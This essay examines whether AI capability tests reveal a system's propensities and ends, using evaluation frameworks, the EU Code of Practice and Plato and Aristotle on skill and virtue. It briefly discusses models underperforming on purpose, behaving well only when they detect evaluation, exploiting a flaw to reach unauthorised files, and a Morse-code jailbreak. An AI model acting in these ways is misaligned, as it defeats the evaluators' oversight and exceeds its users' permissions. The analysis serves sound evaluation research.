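# Whether capability evaluations reveal a system's dispositions and the ends it will pursue

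## What capability tests measure and what people infer from them

A capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, an AI system can do a task when someone asks it to. The tasks range from mathematics and legal reasoning to breaking into computer networks. Developers run these tests on new models, and regulators and outside researchers use the results to judge how far the technology has come and what risks it brings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that such tests "focus on what AI systems can and cannot do".

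People often use capability test results to argue about how a system will behave once it is in use, what it will choose when its instructions are incomplete, or what it is ultimately trying to bring about. Philosophers since antiquity have asked whether a person's abilities reveal such things, and psychologists have gathered evidence on this. The question has practical consequences for AI systems because companies and regulators rely partly on capability results to decide whether a developer should release a model.

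### A test of finding flaws

In a simple security test, an evaluator plants 20 exploitable flaws in a program and tells a model to find as many as it can. The model can read the files, run the program and search the code. After the model has used a fixed amount of computing, the evaluator counts the planted flaws in its report. Suppose the model found 17, and a human security engineer with the same tools and a working day found 12.

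Carro and colleagues break evaluations into parts, and this small example has most of them: a task, a system under test, inputs, a scoring rule and a baseline for comparison. They also count the tools, settings and computing budget as part of the test's context. The result of 17 flaws depends on this context as well as on the model, which might find only nine if it could not run the program.

The example is realistic. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds of dangerous capability. The first is cyber-offence, and its description begins with discovering vulnerabilities in hardware, software and data.

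An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to push its score as high as possible through better prompts, better tools or extra training, a process called elicitation. Without elicitation, the score can be badly misleading. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse the whole exercise and score zero, however much it knows about software. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety provisions appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses this problem. Developers who sign it agree to give testing teams enough engineering time to catch refusals that would make the capability estimate too low and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations.

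This is sensible practice, but it makes the score less useful for predicting how the model will behave. A better capability test removes more of the influence of the model's own inclinations. If the released version would have been reluctant to look for flaws, the evaluators deliberately removed that reluctance for the test.

Suppose that a software company installs the same model as a coding assistant, and a customer asks it to add a login page to a program that has a serious flaw elsewhere. The model's score of 17 out of 20 makes it likely that it could find the flaw, but doesn't show whether it will look for one without being asked. If it finds the flaw, it might tell the customer, repair the code without comment, leave it alone, or use the flaw to reach files that the customer never gave it access to. Four models that each responded in a different one of these ways could all have scored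 17. A model that looks for flaws only when told to has the capability without the matching propensity. A model might also look for flaws at every opportunity and be bad at finding them.

### The terms

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, develop a slightly more exact account of capability for language models: what a system would usually succeed at if it tried.

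A propensity is a kind of disposition, which is a lasting property defined by what something would do in given circumstances. Fragility is the usual example. *The Material Mind*, a work on the philosophy of mind, illustrates it with a vase that falls from a shelf onto a tiled floor. The vase was already fragile while it stood on the shelf, because it would have broken if it had fallen. Similarly, a coding assistant that tends to report flaws still has that tendency in a week when it encounters none.

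Claims about capabilities are conditional, as are claims about dispositions, but their conditions differ. The capability claim "If it tried to find the flaw, it would succeed" assumes that the system tries. The disposition claim "If it met signs of a flaw while doing other work, it would investigate" is about whether the system would try at all. A capability evaluation tests the first kind of claim because the evaluator instructs the system to try.

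Capability and propensity scores also need to be interpreted differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) contrasts capabilities, where higher levels consistently improve performance, with propensities, where both too much and too little can do damage. An assistant that raises the alarm too readily gives its customer too many warnings, while one that is too slow to raise it lets flaws through. So a propensity has no obvious top score for an evaluator to push a system towards, and pushing may change the propensity being studied.

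An end is what an agent acts for. It is final if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it for what it brings about. Suppose the assistant reliably reports flaws. It might do this to keep the customer secure or to win the customer's approval. Either end would produce the same behaviour until a customer made it clear that they didn't want bad news. Measuring a propensity well can therefore fail to show which end the system is pursuing.

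The concept of ends may also not fit present systems well. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, acknowledges that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. For that reason, research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, concentrates on behaviour in practice.

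Ethics has an older distinction between skill and virtue. A skill is a learned ability to do a kind of thing well, and finding 17 of 20 planted flaws is evidence of one. A virtue is a settled good state of character, which includes choosing and caring rightly as well as acting rightly. An honest security engineer and a criminal hacker may have the same skill, in which case they would find the same number of planted flaws. But the engineer reports what she finds, even when she could profit from keeping quiet, and cares what happens to the people who depend on the software.

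### Four inferences

Arguments from test results to conduct tend to run together several steps that deserve separate treatment. Four of them matter most here.

- From "can" to "will": the model found 17 flaws, so it will go looking for flaws, or exploit them. This is weak as it stands, because the evaluator supplied the aim, and the conclusion is about what the model does without one.
- From "cannot" to "will not": the model is unable to find flaws, so it will not break into anything by means of them. This is much stronger, since nothing does what it is unable to do, although a model can still make the attempt.
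- From "knows what is right" to "will do it": the model answers every question about responsible disclosure correctly, so it will disclose responsibly. Such knowledge bears on choice more directly than a knack for finding flaws does, but a model can pass an exam on good conduct simply by knowing the expected answer.
- From "failed the test" to "cannot": the model found nothing, so it is unable to find flaws. The strength of this step depends almost entirely on the elicitation, because a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or deliberate underperformance can all produce the same low score.

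A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed a hacking test takes two of these steps at once, from failure to inability and from inability to restraint. The argument is only as strong as the weaker step, which is usually the first. Shevlane and colleagues describe a well-known case in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier scores that the model was incapable of the harder tasks would have been wrong, even though the scoring was sound. The *Singapore Consensus* gives a more alarming example of a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody had discovered before its release.

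Even a correct finding that a system cannot do something applies only to that system with particular tools. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply the missing ability. They also leave the harm caused by models that do important work incompetently to other kinds of test. For example, a coding assistant that is too bad at finding security flaws to break into other systems may well write a login page that contains one.

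Shevlane and colleagues argue that when a language model says it does not object to being shut down, this gives no evidence of how it would act if it had a genuine or more convincing opportunity to preserve itself. Their argument seems right for an assertion on its own, but it leaves open how closely a model's stated judgements match its conduct across many cases, which researchers can measure.

What a system can do is only weak evidence of what it will do, but it does limit what the system might do, so a newly discovered ability gives evaluators new conduct to look for. Situational awareness, which Shevlane and colleagues include in their list of capabilities, also affects how to interpret behaviour under test. Part of it is the ability to tell whether one is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use. A model that can do this may still behave the same everywhere, but its good behaviour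 under test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it would be for a model that could not tell the difference.

### Capabilities and propensities in safety rules

The present division of safety testing into dangerous-capability evaluation and alignment evaluation goes back to Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluation tests "whether it has the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". The group expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest part to build, because the evaluator needs assurance that the model will behave well across a very wide range of settings, most of which no test will reproduce.

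As a rule of thumb for the meantime, they also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. This is a cautious policy for people who do not know what the model will do, though it is easily mistaken for an inference from what the model can do to what it will do. Where the worry is misuse, the policy does not require the model to have bad tendencies of its own. If a criminal asks the flaw-finding model to attack a hospital, the criminal supplies the harmful goal and the model only has to comply.

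In practice, companies have mostly focused on capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of leading developers and finds that the developers generally assess certain capabilities as part of managing risk because they consider them precursors to harm. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents that work through a computer's command line, objects that the main research evaluations of catastrophic risk, including some that test for deception, examine isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers designed.

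The EU Code goes further on paper. An appendix to its safety chapter lists possible sources of large-scale ("systemic") risk, with separate headings for capabilities and propensities. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The safety chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The appendix gives no general definition of capabilities but lists fourteen, including "offensive cyber capabilities" and "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". It does explain propensities, which "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Its ten examples include misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)",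 so deception appears in both lists.

Some of the traits listed as propensities partly reflect capability. They include "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. A model may get a fact wrong because it doesn't know it, which is a gap in capability, but answering confidently anyway is a propensity.

The Code treats capabilities and propensities equally when identifying risks, but gives capabilities priority when deciding whether those risks are acceptable. Signatories sort risks into measurable tiers, which must be "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". This priority is probably due partly to the requirement that tiers be measurable. It also fits the underlying law, since *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's site, describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities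 and reach.

A similar imbalance appears in the provision that exempts a model from independent outside testing if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Developers must measure the new model's capabilities, and its benchmark scores must be no higher than the old model's, within a negligible margin. For propensities, the provision requires only that no known differences would foreseeably add materially to the risk, so developers can rely partly on not having noticed any.

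This is partly excusable given the state of the science. The *Singapore Consensus* says that estimating how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. In discussing loss of control, it describes propensities in terms of how often and why systems use such capabilities against their developers' preferences. But it also says that "the science of evaluating the propensities and capabilities of frontier AI systems remains nascent", and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

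Eighteen months later, researchers were still checking their tests of propensity. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. One language model wrote the questions and labelled each with the range of trait levels, on a seven-level scale, for which the intended answer would be correct. Another model then judged that range without seeing the label. The two models' ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Romero and colleagues note that this comparison does not estimate the propensity of any AI system.

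## Plato and Aristotle on skills that can be used for good or ill

Greek philosophers argued in the fourth century BC about what a person's abilities show about their conduct. In Plato's short dialogue *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts that he once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself. Socrates leads him to two conclusions that almost nobody believes: that the truthful man and the liar are the same man, and that someone who does wrong on purpose is better than someone who does it by accident. Plato's pupil Aristotle mentions the dialogue by name in his *Metaphysics* and rejects both arguments.

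### The expert and the liar

The conversation starts with Hippias's claim that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus wily, by which he means false, and that these are opposite kinds of man. Socrates asks whether liars are unable to do things, as sick people are. Hippias says that they have great power, especially to deceive, and that they know what they are doing. He agrees that a man without the power to speak falsely would not be a liar. He also agrees that the false are those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods, an admission that becomes important later.

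Socrates then turns to arithmetic, at which Hippias excels. If someone asked Hippias for three times seven hundred, he could give the true answer faster and better than anyone. He could also give a false answer every time, if he wanted to, because he knows to avoid 2,100. An ignorant man who tried to lie might say the right number by accident. So the person most able to tell the truth about sums is also the most able to lie about them. Socrates gets the same result for geometry and astronomy, and challenges Hippias to name any branch of knowledge where it fails. He concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same person, and that Achilles is no different from Odysseus.

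Socrates is mostly right that lying reliably about arithmetic takes knowledge. He slightly exaggerates how often an ignorant liar would tell the truth by accident, since a random guess will rarely be 2,100, but on a yes-or-no question such a liar would tell the truth about half the time. But it doesn't follow that the expert is a liar. If nobody is false without the power to deceive, then everyone who lies about arithmetic has some power over arithmetic. Socrates needs the converse, that whoever has the power is a liar, and he gets it only from the summary, which defined liars by what they are able to do.

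Aristotle objects to the assumption that a man who can deceive is false. His definition of a false man includes readily telling falsehoods and liking them for their own sake, as well as being good at getting others to believe them. Hippias could be the best in Greece at calculation and still have no desire to lie about numbers.

### The runner who loses on purpose

Hippias and Socrates return to Homer. Achilles says he hates a man who hides one thing in his heart and says another, but Socrates points out that Achilles tells Odysseus he will sail home in the morning and then tells Ajax something quite different. Hippias answers that Achilles did this unintentionally, whereas Odysseus lies deliberately. Socrates replies that this makes Odysseus the better man, because their earlier argument found the deliberate liar to be abler. Hippias is shocked and objects that people forgive those who do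 harm unwittingly, and that the laws are much harsher towards deliberate wrongdoing.

Socrates defends his claim with many examples. Of two men who run slowly, the better runner is the one who does it on purpose, since the other has no choice. A wrestler who lets himself be thrown is better than one who can't help it. Anyone would rather have feet that limp at will than feet that limp involuntarily. Socrates makes the same point about voices that sing out of tune, rudders, horses, and archers who miss. A doctor who harms a patient's body on purpose knows more medicine than one who does it by mistake. Socrates then asks whether our own minds, which we also want in the best condition, will be better if they do evil voluntarily or involuntarily. Hippias says it would be terrible if deliberate wrongdoers were better than involuntary ones.

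Socrates therefore tries a more formal argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is the more just, and the better.
3. That soul is also more able to do both good and disgraceful acts, and when it does disgraceful ones it does them voluntarily.
4. A good man is a man with a good soul.
5. So the man who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

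Hippias says that he can't agree. Socrates says that he can't agree with himself either.

The first premise fails if "power" and "knowledge" mean what they meant in the examples, an ability that its owner can use either way. The examples show that someone with great ability can perform badly on purpose, but they compare only people's ability, not their worth. If the runner who deliberately runs slowly has taken a bribe, he is still the faster man, though his team should still throw him out. The argument works only if justice resembles speed, so that a man could remain just while he cheated. But part of being just is not wanting to cheat, and none of the options Socrates offers Hippias includes what a person wants.

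The gap is easy to miss because several of the examples are instruments. It makes sense to prefer a rudder that steers badly only when the helmsman wants it to, because the helmsman supplies the aim. But nobody directs a person's mind from outside as a helmsman directs a rudder, so the mind's aims are part of its condition.

Aristotle says that in the example of the limping feet, Plato means mimicking a limp. A man who mimics a limp has two sound legs. If he were willingly lame, he would presumably be worse than a man lame against his will, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of moral character. The runner who dawdles is likewise only imitating slowness and can speed up when he likes, but a man who deliberately cheats his business partner is actually cheating.

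### Whether Socrates accepts the conclusion

Socrates says he thinks voluntary wrongdoers are better, but admits that he sometimes thinks the opposite. He blames the earlier argument for his present state, which he compares to an attack of illness. Scholars disagree about how to read this, according to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*. Some think that Socrates, and Plato with him, are committed to the conclusion because Socrates affirms the likeness between virtue and craft from which it follows. Others read the ending as a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which Plato draws an absurd consequence from that likeness to discredit it.

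The interpretation depends largely on the words "if there be such a man". In other dialogues Socrates maintains that nobody does wrong willingly. If he means that here too, the conclusion is true but describes no one. *The Sage and the Sophist* presents a similar reading by the commentator O'Brien, who says Plato joins two questions he usually treats separately: whether virtue is knowledge and ability, and whether anyone does wrong intentionally. In *The Moral Intellectualism of Plato's Socrates*, Balaban (2009) complains that commentators have not taken Socrates seriously enough. Balaban thinks Socrates means both that deliberate wrongdoers are better and that there are none, so the world contains no liars, only people who know and people who don't.

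This makes the dialogue consistent, but it needs an extra premise. Doctors can misuse medical knowledge. If nobody can misuse knowledge of justice, something has to explain the difference, and the usual explanation is that everyone wants what is good for them and that anyone who understood justice would see that it is good. With that premise in place, the wise man's conduct does become predictable, but the prediction now rests on a claim about what he wants as well as on what he knows. (Whether people always do what they judge best is a further matter, the problem of weakness of will.)

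### Why a power needs a decision

Aristotle accepts one half of the argument of the *Hippias Minor*, that a craft works in both directions, and tries to explain why. Book Theta of the *Metaphysics* divides powers into rational and non-rational. A rational power works through an account (*logos*) of its subject. Heat, a non-rational power, can only heat, but medicine, a rational one, can produce both health and disease, because the account of health also shows, by negation, what disease is. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates this with an ancient theory on which health is the due measure of hot and wet elements in a living body, and disease is the lack of that measure. A doctor who knows how to restore the balance also knows what upsetting it would involve.

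A few chapters later Aristotle argues that such powers cannot work by themselves. When something hot meets something it can heat, and the conditions are right, heating must follow. If medicine worked like that, a doctor who met a suitable patient would have to make him healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Desire or choice must therefore determine which result the doctor produces. Once he decisively desires one of them and the circumstances are right, he must act on that desire. Predicting what he will do therefore requires knowing at least what he is able to do, what condition the patient is in, and what the doctor wants.

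### Why virtue is different

Unlike these skills, justice is a state of character, according to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Someone who has it is inclined towards just acts, performs them, and wants justice done. Aristotle says that the same capacity or science relates to both of two contraries, but a state that is one of two contraries does not produce the results of the other. Health, for example, makes people walk as healthy people do and never makes them hobble. Likewise, justice never leads anyone to cheat a partner. Someone who is usually fair may still cheat, but something other than fairness leads him to do it.

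In Book II, Aristotle explains what else virtue involves while answering a puzzle. (The Victorian translation by F. H. Peters is available from Standard Ebooks.) People are supposed to become just by doing just acts, but it seems they must already be just to do them, as only someone who knows grammar can write grammatically. He replies that a person can write a correct sentence by luck or with someone else's help, and that crafts and virtues differ anyway. A well-made product is good in itself, however its maker came to make it. But a just act is done justly only if the person knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts, in the words that the *Introduction* quotes, from "a firm and unchangeable character". Of these conditions, only knowledge matters for having a craft, and it matters least for having a virtue.

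A master carpenter can judge an apprentice's skill by inspecting a table he made, but a lender learns much less about a borrower's character from a repaid loan. The borrower may have paid because he owed the money or because he hoped to borrow more.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor*, that it is better to err willingly than unwillingly, for craft but not for virtue. He defines skill as a disposition to make things with true reasoning, and separates making from acting. In the next chapter he says that someone who errs willingly is preferable in a craft, but worse in the virtues and in practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to act. A piano teacher who plays a wrong note so that her pupil can hear the mistake is no worse a pianist for it, but a man who deliberately pays less than he owes is more unjust than one who miscounts.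 This gives a rough test of whether an excellence is a skill or a virtue. It is a skill if failing on purpose reflects better on someone than failing by accident.

Aristotle's vocabulary is less consistent than this suggests. In Book VI he calls skill a disposition, the term he also uses for virtue. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, points out that the *Eudemian Ethics* describes virtue as a power. Grgić also notes that a virtuous person understands bad actions as well as good ones, so the knowledge involved in virtue covers both contraries, as a doctor's does. For these reasons, Grgić doesn't base the distinction on the passage about health.

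For Grgić, the deciding difference between skill and virtue is how people exercise them. Exercising a skill takes knowledge and a separate desire to use it, whereas in virtue the knowledge and the desire are inseparable. When a friendly person raises her arm to greet someone, her friendliness already governs what she wants and decides, so she needs no independent wish to prompt her to use a social technique. This seems a better basis for the distinction than the labels, because it explains why the bribed runner is still fast but the deliberate cheat is no longer just.

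### Whether a power ever shows the choice

Aristotle's discussion shows that knowing a person's craft, considered on its own, does not tell you what they will choose to do with it, but this does not hold for everything a person has the power to do. A healer and a poisoner, for example, could pass the same medical examination. Campbell quotes W. D. Ross, who wrote in a 1924 commentary that the same account may accompany the desire to cure in one case and the desire to kill in another, and that the desire explains the difference.

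For some powers, knowing the power and the circumstances is enough to predict what will happen, so the rule is too strong if it is applied to all powers. Someone who knows that there is wax on a hot stove can predict that the wax will melt. Certain human abilities are similar. Grgić cites the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example that if someone within earshot speaks a language you know, you can't help understanding it. Grgić replies that understanding is not a rational power in Aristotle's sense, because it is not the origin of a change in anything else. That reply protects Aristotle's classification, but Kenny's example still counts against the general rule, since the ability and the circumstances are enough to predict that the listener will understand.

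The lack of a power is also informative. An ignorant man who tries to build a house may produce a useless one, but Grgić remarks that his success or failure would be pure luck. Only a builder can reliably build a bad house on purpose. So when a harm shows signs of expertise, it is reasonable to look for an expert, but not to assume that any particular expert caused it.

Abilities are also evidence about the past because, as Aristotle notes, people acquire powers such as flute-playing by practice. A fine flautist must have practised for years, and she probably wanted to for at least some of them, so her skill is modest evidence that she will choose to play in her free time. Aristotle does not draw this conclusion, and it would be wrong about a flautist whose parents forced her to practise and who now hates the instrument.

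### Whether medicine leans towards health

Medicine may not be neutral between curing and killing. Aristotle says that a science like medicine deals with one of two contraries by its own nature and with the other only accidentally. Grgić goes further and argues that a doctor, acting as a doctor, cannot decide not to heal, because on Aristotle's view people deliberate about means and not about their ends (Grgić concedes that this claim is controversial). On this account, a doctor who prescribes a lethal drug is acting as something else, such as an enemy who has concluded that medicine is the best means of revenge.

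If Grgić is right, knowing that someone is acting as a doctor reveals one of her ends, but only because the description "acting as a doctor" already includes that end. She may also be the patient's heir, and we can't tell from her medical knowledge whether she will visit him as his doctor or as his heir.

Campbell explains the asymmetry by arguing that health comes first because it is a single condition that one can define directly, whereas the innumerable ways of being ill have in common only that they fall short of health. He grants that people presumably developed medicine to heal, but he thinks Aristotle is making a deeper point about the order in which one has to define things. This reading makes the asymmetry even less useful for predicting conduct, because the priority of health in medicine is then no evidence that doctors are kind.

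Campbell also disagrees with most commentators about what a rational power does. He takes Aristotle's statement that medicine is "of contraries" to mean only that one body of knowledge lets its owner contemplate two opposed things. Most commentators think that exercising medicine means bringing about one of two opposite changes. They have good evidence, since Aristotle calls these powers origins of change in something else and groups medicine with heat, whose exercise is plainly a change. Campbell's main argument is that Aristotle supports the statement about contraries with a general principle, that the same knowledge covers both opposites, and elsewhere applies this principle to purely theoretical study, which produces nothing. On Campbell's reading, curing and poisoning happen only when desire is added to the knowledge. He cites *On the Soul*, where Aristotle observes that a person with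 medical knowledge may not heal, because something other than knowledge is in control.

Campbell's case is careful, but it requires reading some apparently plain remarks about producing contrary effects in a less obvious sense. Who is right makes little difference to the question of what a power reveals. The usual view is that medicine can lead to either result and desire selects one, while Campbell holds that medicine leads to thoughts and that nothing happens to the patient without desire.

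Grgić argues that reasoning, not desire, chooses between healing and harming. By the time desire moves the doctor's body, reasoning has already settled on one of them as the best means to some further end. He also distinguishes having a power in general, as a builder does even while asleep, from having the power to act here and now. Power in this second sense already includes a desire and is no longer two-sided, so anyone who knew that a doctor had it would know what she was about to do. But to know that she had it, they would first have to find out what she wanted.

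### Two-way powers since Aristotle

Philosophers now apply the term "two-way power" to more than crafts. A person seems able either to raise her arm or to refrain from raising it, and the *Introduction* explains that many regard this kind of power as the mark of an agent. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, who defend the idea, trace it to Aristotle, but several recent papers deny that he held it.

Grgić objects that a power is genuinely two-sided only if its owner doesn't have one half because of the other. A single power to raise and lower one's arm would qualify, but medicine does not, because a doctor can cause disease only because she can cause health. Steward infers from a sentence in Book Theta about what "the animal" desires that Aristotle had in mind a power humans share with some other animals. Campbell replies that the word "animal" is in Ross's translation but not in the Greek, and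 that Aristotle restricts choice to adult human beings. A third critic, Kim Frost, concludes that Aristotle's account of two-way powers "has little to do with freedom".

If these critics are right, the medical example shows only that a doctor's knowledge does not determine whether she will heal or harm, not that she could just as easily do either, given her character. A kind doctor may be unable to bring herself to poison a patient, even though her medical knowledge would serve her equally well for that.

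The idea of a power to choose either way has another source. The *Introduction* traces it from the Stoics through Augustine to medieval philosophers, who called this power the will and argued about whether it must obey the intellect. Suppose that the apostle Peter, out of fear, concludes that denying Christ is the best course, all things considered. The intellectualists, who included Godfrey of Fontaines and on one reading Thomas Aquinas, held that his choice must follow this judgement. Voluntarists such as John Duns Scotus held that he could still choose not to deny Christ, or make no choice at all. Knowing Peter's final judgement would therefore be enough to predict his choice if the intellectualists are right, but not if Scotus is.

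The same uncertainty has returned in the recent debate as a dispute about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The *Introduction* lists Steward, Thomas Pink and E. J. Lowe among those who think two-way powers could not exist in a deterministic world, while Alvarez and Frost have explored ways they could. If Alvarez and Frost are right, a doctor might have a real two-way power to treat a patient or refuse, even if earlier facts about her had already settled which she would do. Someone could predict her choice from enough of those facts, but would need to know about her wants and circumstances as well as her medical training.

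## The modern dispute over whether virtue is a skill

Several philosophers now think Aristotle separated virtue from skill too sharply. If they are right, and honesty or kindness is a skill much as chess is, an examiner might be able to test someone's character by setting suitable exercises and marking the results.

Julia Annas and Matt Stichter are two leading defenders of the comparison. Annas says that virtue is like a skill, while Stichter says that it is a skill. Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, compares their positions and finds that neither counts skills as character traits, so neither has to accept that being skilled makes someone a good person. Stichter claims that virtues are the skills that deal with moral matters, and that these skills, unlike others, also require practical wisdom.

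Stichter's claim would not by itself make character testable. A test of skill measures how well people do when they are told to try. It would reveal character only if having a skill included wanting to use it, and wanting to use it for the right things. Much of the modern dispute is about whether having a skill includes these desires.

### Why virtue looks different from skill

*The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* (Dougherty, 2020) lists seven objections to comparing virtue to skill, four of them from Aristotle. The objections about motivation matter most for testing.

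One argument against treating virtue as a skill is that a skill is only a capacity to act well, whereas a virtue is a disposition to do so. Someone who stays out of the water all year may still be able to swim, but a person who knew how to comfort others and never did it wouldn't be kind.

Another objection to treating virtue as a skill is Aristotle's point that deliberate mistakes count against a person's virtue but not their skill. Its most famous modern advocate is the British philosopher Philippa Foot.

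Another objection to treating virtue as a skill is that skills such as medicine can serve bad ends, while virtues supposedly cannot. This objection is less secure, because some philosophers think that virtues can serve bad ends too. A bank robber may need courage, for instance. If these philosophers are right, even a perfect test of courage would not show an examiner what the brave person was going to do.

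### Three performers

Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, discusses three cases that seem to support these objections. In the first, an expert tennis player can't be bothered to try one day and plays only competently. A spectator might underrate her, but she hasn't lost any skill, and she can prove it the next day by playing properly. But if a man makes only a half-hearted attempt to help a friend, a better attempt the next day won't show that he was fully kind all along. Stichter quotes the philosopher Gary Watson: "Not trying can be a failure of virtue but not of skill."

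A coach who wants to know how good a player is should therefore judge by the player's best performances, just as an evaluator tries to get the highest score out of a model. A person's best behavior is much weaker evidence of kindness, since almost anyone can be kind for an afternoon when someone is watching.

In the second case, a surgeon practises medicine to get rich. She has to concentrate on her patients' welfare to succeed, and she may be as expert as a colleague who cares about them. But if all of a man's kind acts turned out to come from a selfish desire, people would stop calling him kind, however reliably he performed them. Even a long record of good behaviour could fail to show this difference, unless it included occasions when kindness didn't serve the selfish desire.

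The third case is a chess master who loses a game on purpose as part of an illegal betting scheme. Like the runner who dawdles, she keeps her skill. Stichter says that losing without making it obvious may even take great skill. By contrast, learning that a cruel remark was deliberate only makes the speaker look worse.

The philosopher Robert Roberts argued against this last contrast. In his view, a man who deliberately fails to be patient may have acted wrongly, but has shown only that he chose not to use his patience, not that he lacks it. Stichter replies that choosing not to be patient when morality requires it is itself a failure of patience. The two may mean different things by "patience", which can be an ability to put up with delay and provocation or a trait that includes being willing to do so. An examiner could measure the ability by insulting volunteers who had agreed to stay calm,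 but would learn little about how they treat a slow cashier.

### Annas on aspiring and misdirected skill

According to Dougherty's account of *Intelligent Virtue*, Annas compares virtue only to skills that require "the drive to aspire". A learner with this drive wants to understand why experts act as they do, to work from her own understanding instead of copying, and to keep improving. Building, tennis and playing the piano require it, but tying shoelaces doesn't. This restriction makes Annas's position harder to refute, because counterexamples from simple skills don't apply to it. It also fits the way people learn, since a pianist who only copied her teacher's finger movements wouldn't know how to play a new piece.

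If Annas is right, an examiner who established that someone was really skilled at the piano would also have learned something about what she wanted. Dougherty objects that people need a drive to improve in order to acquire such skills, but not in order to have them. The best builder in the world might lose all interest in improving and still be the best. He adds that drives belong to people and not to skills, so it can make sense to demand continual improvement of doctors without demanding it of everyone who knows some medicine.

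Annas could reply that a builder who has lost the drive no longer has the kind of skill she means. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, criticises a similar move in her earlier work. There she said that a genuine skill must be teachable, and that people who have it must grasp the principles of the whole field and be able to explain their decisions. A man who became a plumber just by watching someone else seems to be a counterexample. Annas answered that she was interested in the structure of genuine skills, not in everyday ideas about skill. Stichter warns that this answer becomes a problem if she dismisses every counterexample by definition, though he grants that she doesn't always do so.

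The reply would also make skill harder to test. If only people who still want to improve count as skilled, a flawless recital doesn't prove that a pianist is skilled. The examiner would have to find out separately whether she wants to improve, which the test was supposed to reveal.

Annas (2016), in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, grants that a trained painter can turn out kitsch for money, and that a skilled cricketer can take money from betting syndicates to bat badly at agreed moments. But she imagines people who learn their skills for such purposes from the start. The painter learns only what she needs for pictures that sell, and the cricketer practises losing as much as winning. They never come to care about the standards of painting or cricket, and Annas thinks their skill is limited as a result. She has argued elsewhere that a doctor who uses her skill to murder is misdirecting the skill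 itself away from its proper end, not just switching it from a good end to a bad one.

If this is right, bad aims might sometimes show up in a test as gaps in skill. An examiner could ask the kitsch painter for an unsentimental portrait and find that she can't paint one. But the cricketer has to be good enough to get picked for the team before anyone will pay him to fail. In another of Annas's examples, a son learns the family business from his honest father but thinks only about money, and ends up cheating clients. She says he has learned the same kinds of actions as an honest person would, such as how to market things, so the father and son might well get the same mark on a marketing exam. She also accepts that a cruel person may read other people's reactions as well as a tactful one does.

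Annas suggests that clever wrongdoers may undermine themselves because their outlook is narrow, but she warns against overstating this, since some die prosperous. Her account of misdirected learning also doesn't cover people who turn to wrongdoing after their training. The murderous doctor may have trained with the best of intentions, in which case her skill would have no gap to find.

We can know the proper end of medicine without knowing what a particular doctor wants, which was also the difficulty with Grgić's argument about acting as a doctor. Some skills also have bad ends. Stichter mentions torture, which someone could become expert at and remain thoroughly committed to.

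### Judging the performer

Stichter accepts the usual judgements about his three cases but thinks they compare different things, because we tend to judge performances when we discuss skill, whereas we judge people when we discuss virtue. He follows Watson, who pointed out that someone can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player, because a good tennis player is also committed to the game. Similarly, a surgeon who recommends expensive operations that her patients don't need is a bad doctor, however well she operates. The chess master who throws a game is more skilled than an opponent who blunders while trying hard, but the opponent shows more commitment to chess. Stichter argues that motives therefore count in judging performers, just as they do in judging virtue.

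He is right that people judge doctors in both ways, but they need different evidence for each judgement. The surgeon's results show how well she operates, but only her pattern of recommendations shows whether she puts her income before her patients. An examiner who watched every operation but never saw the patients' notes would think her excellent, even if the patients hadn't needed surgery.

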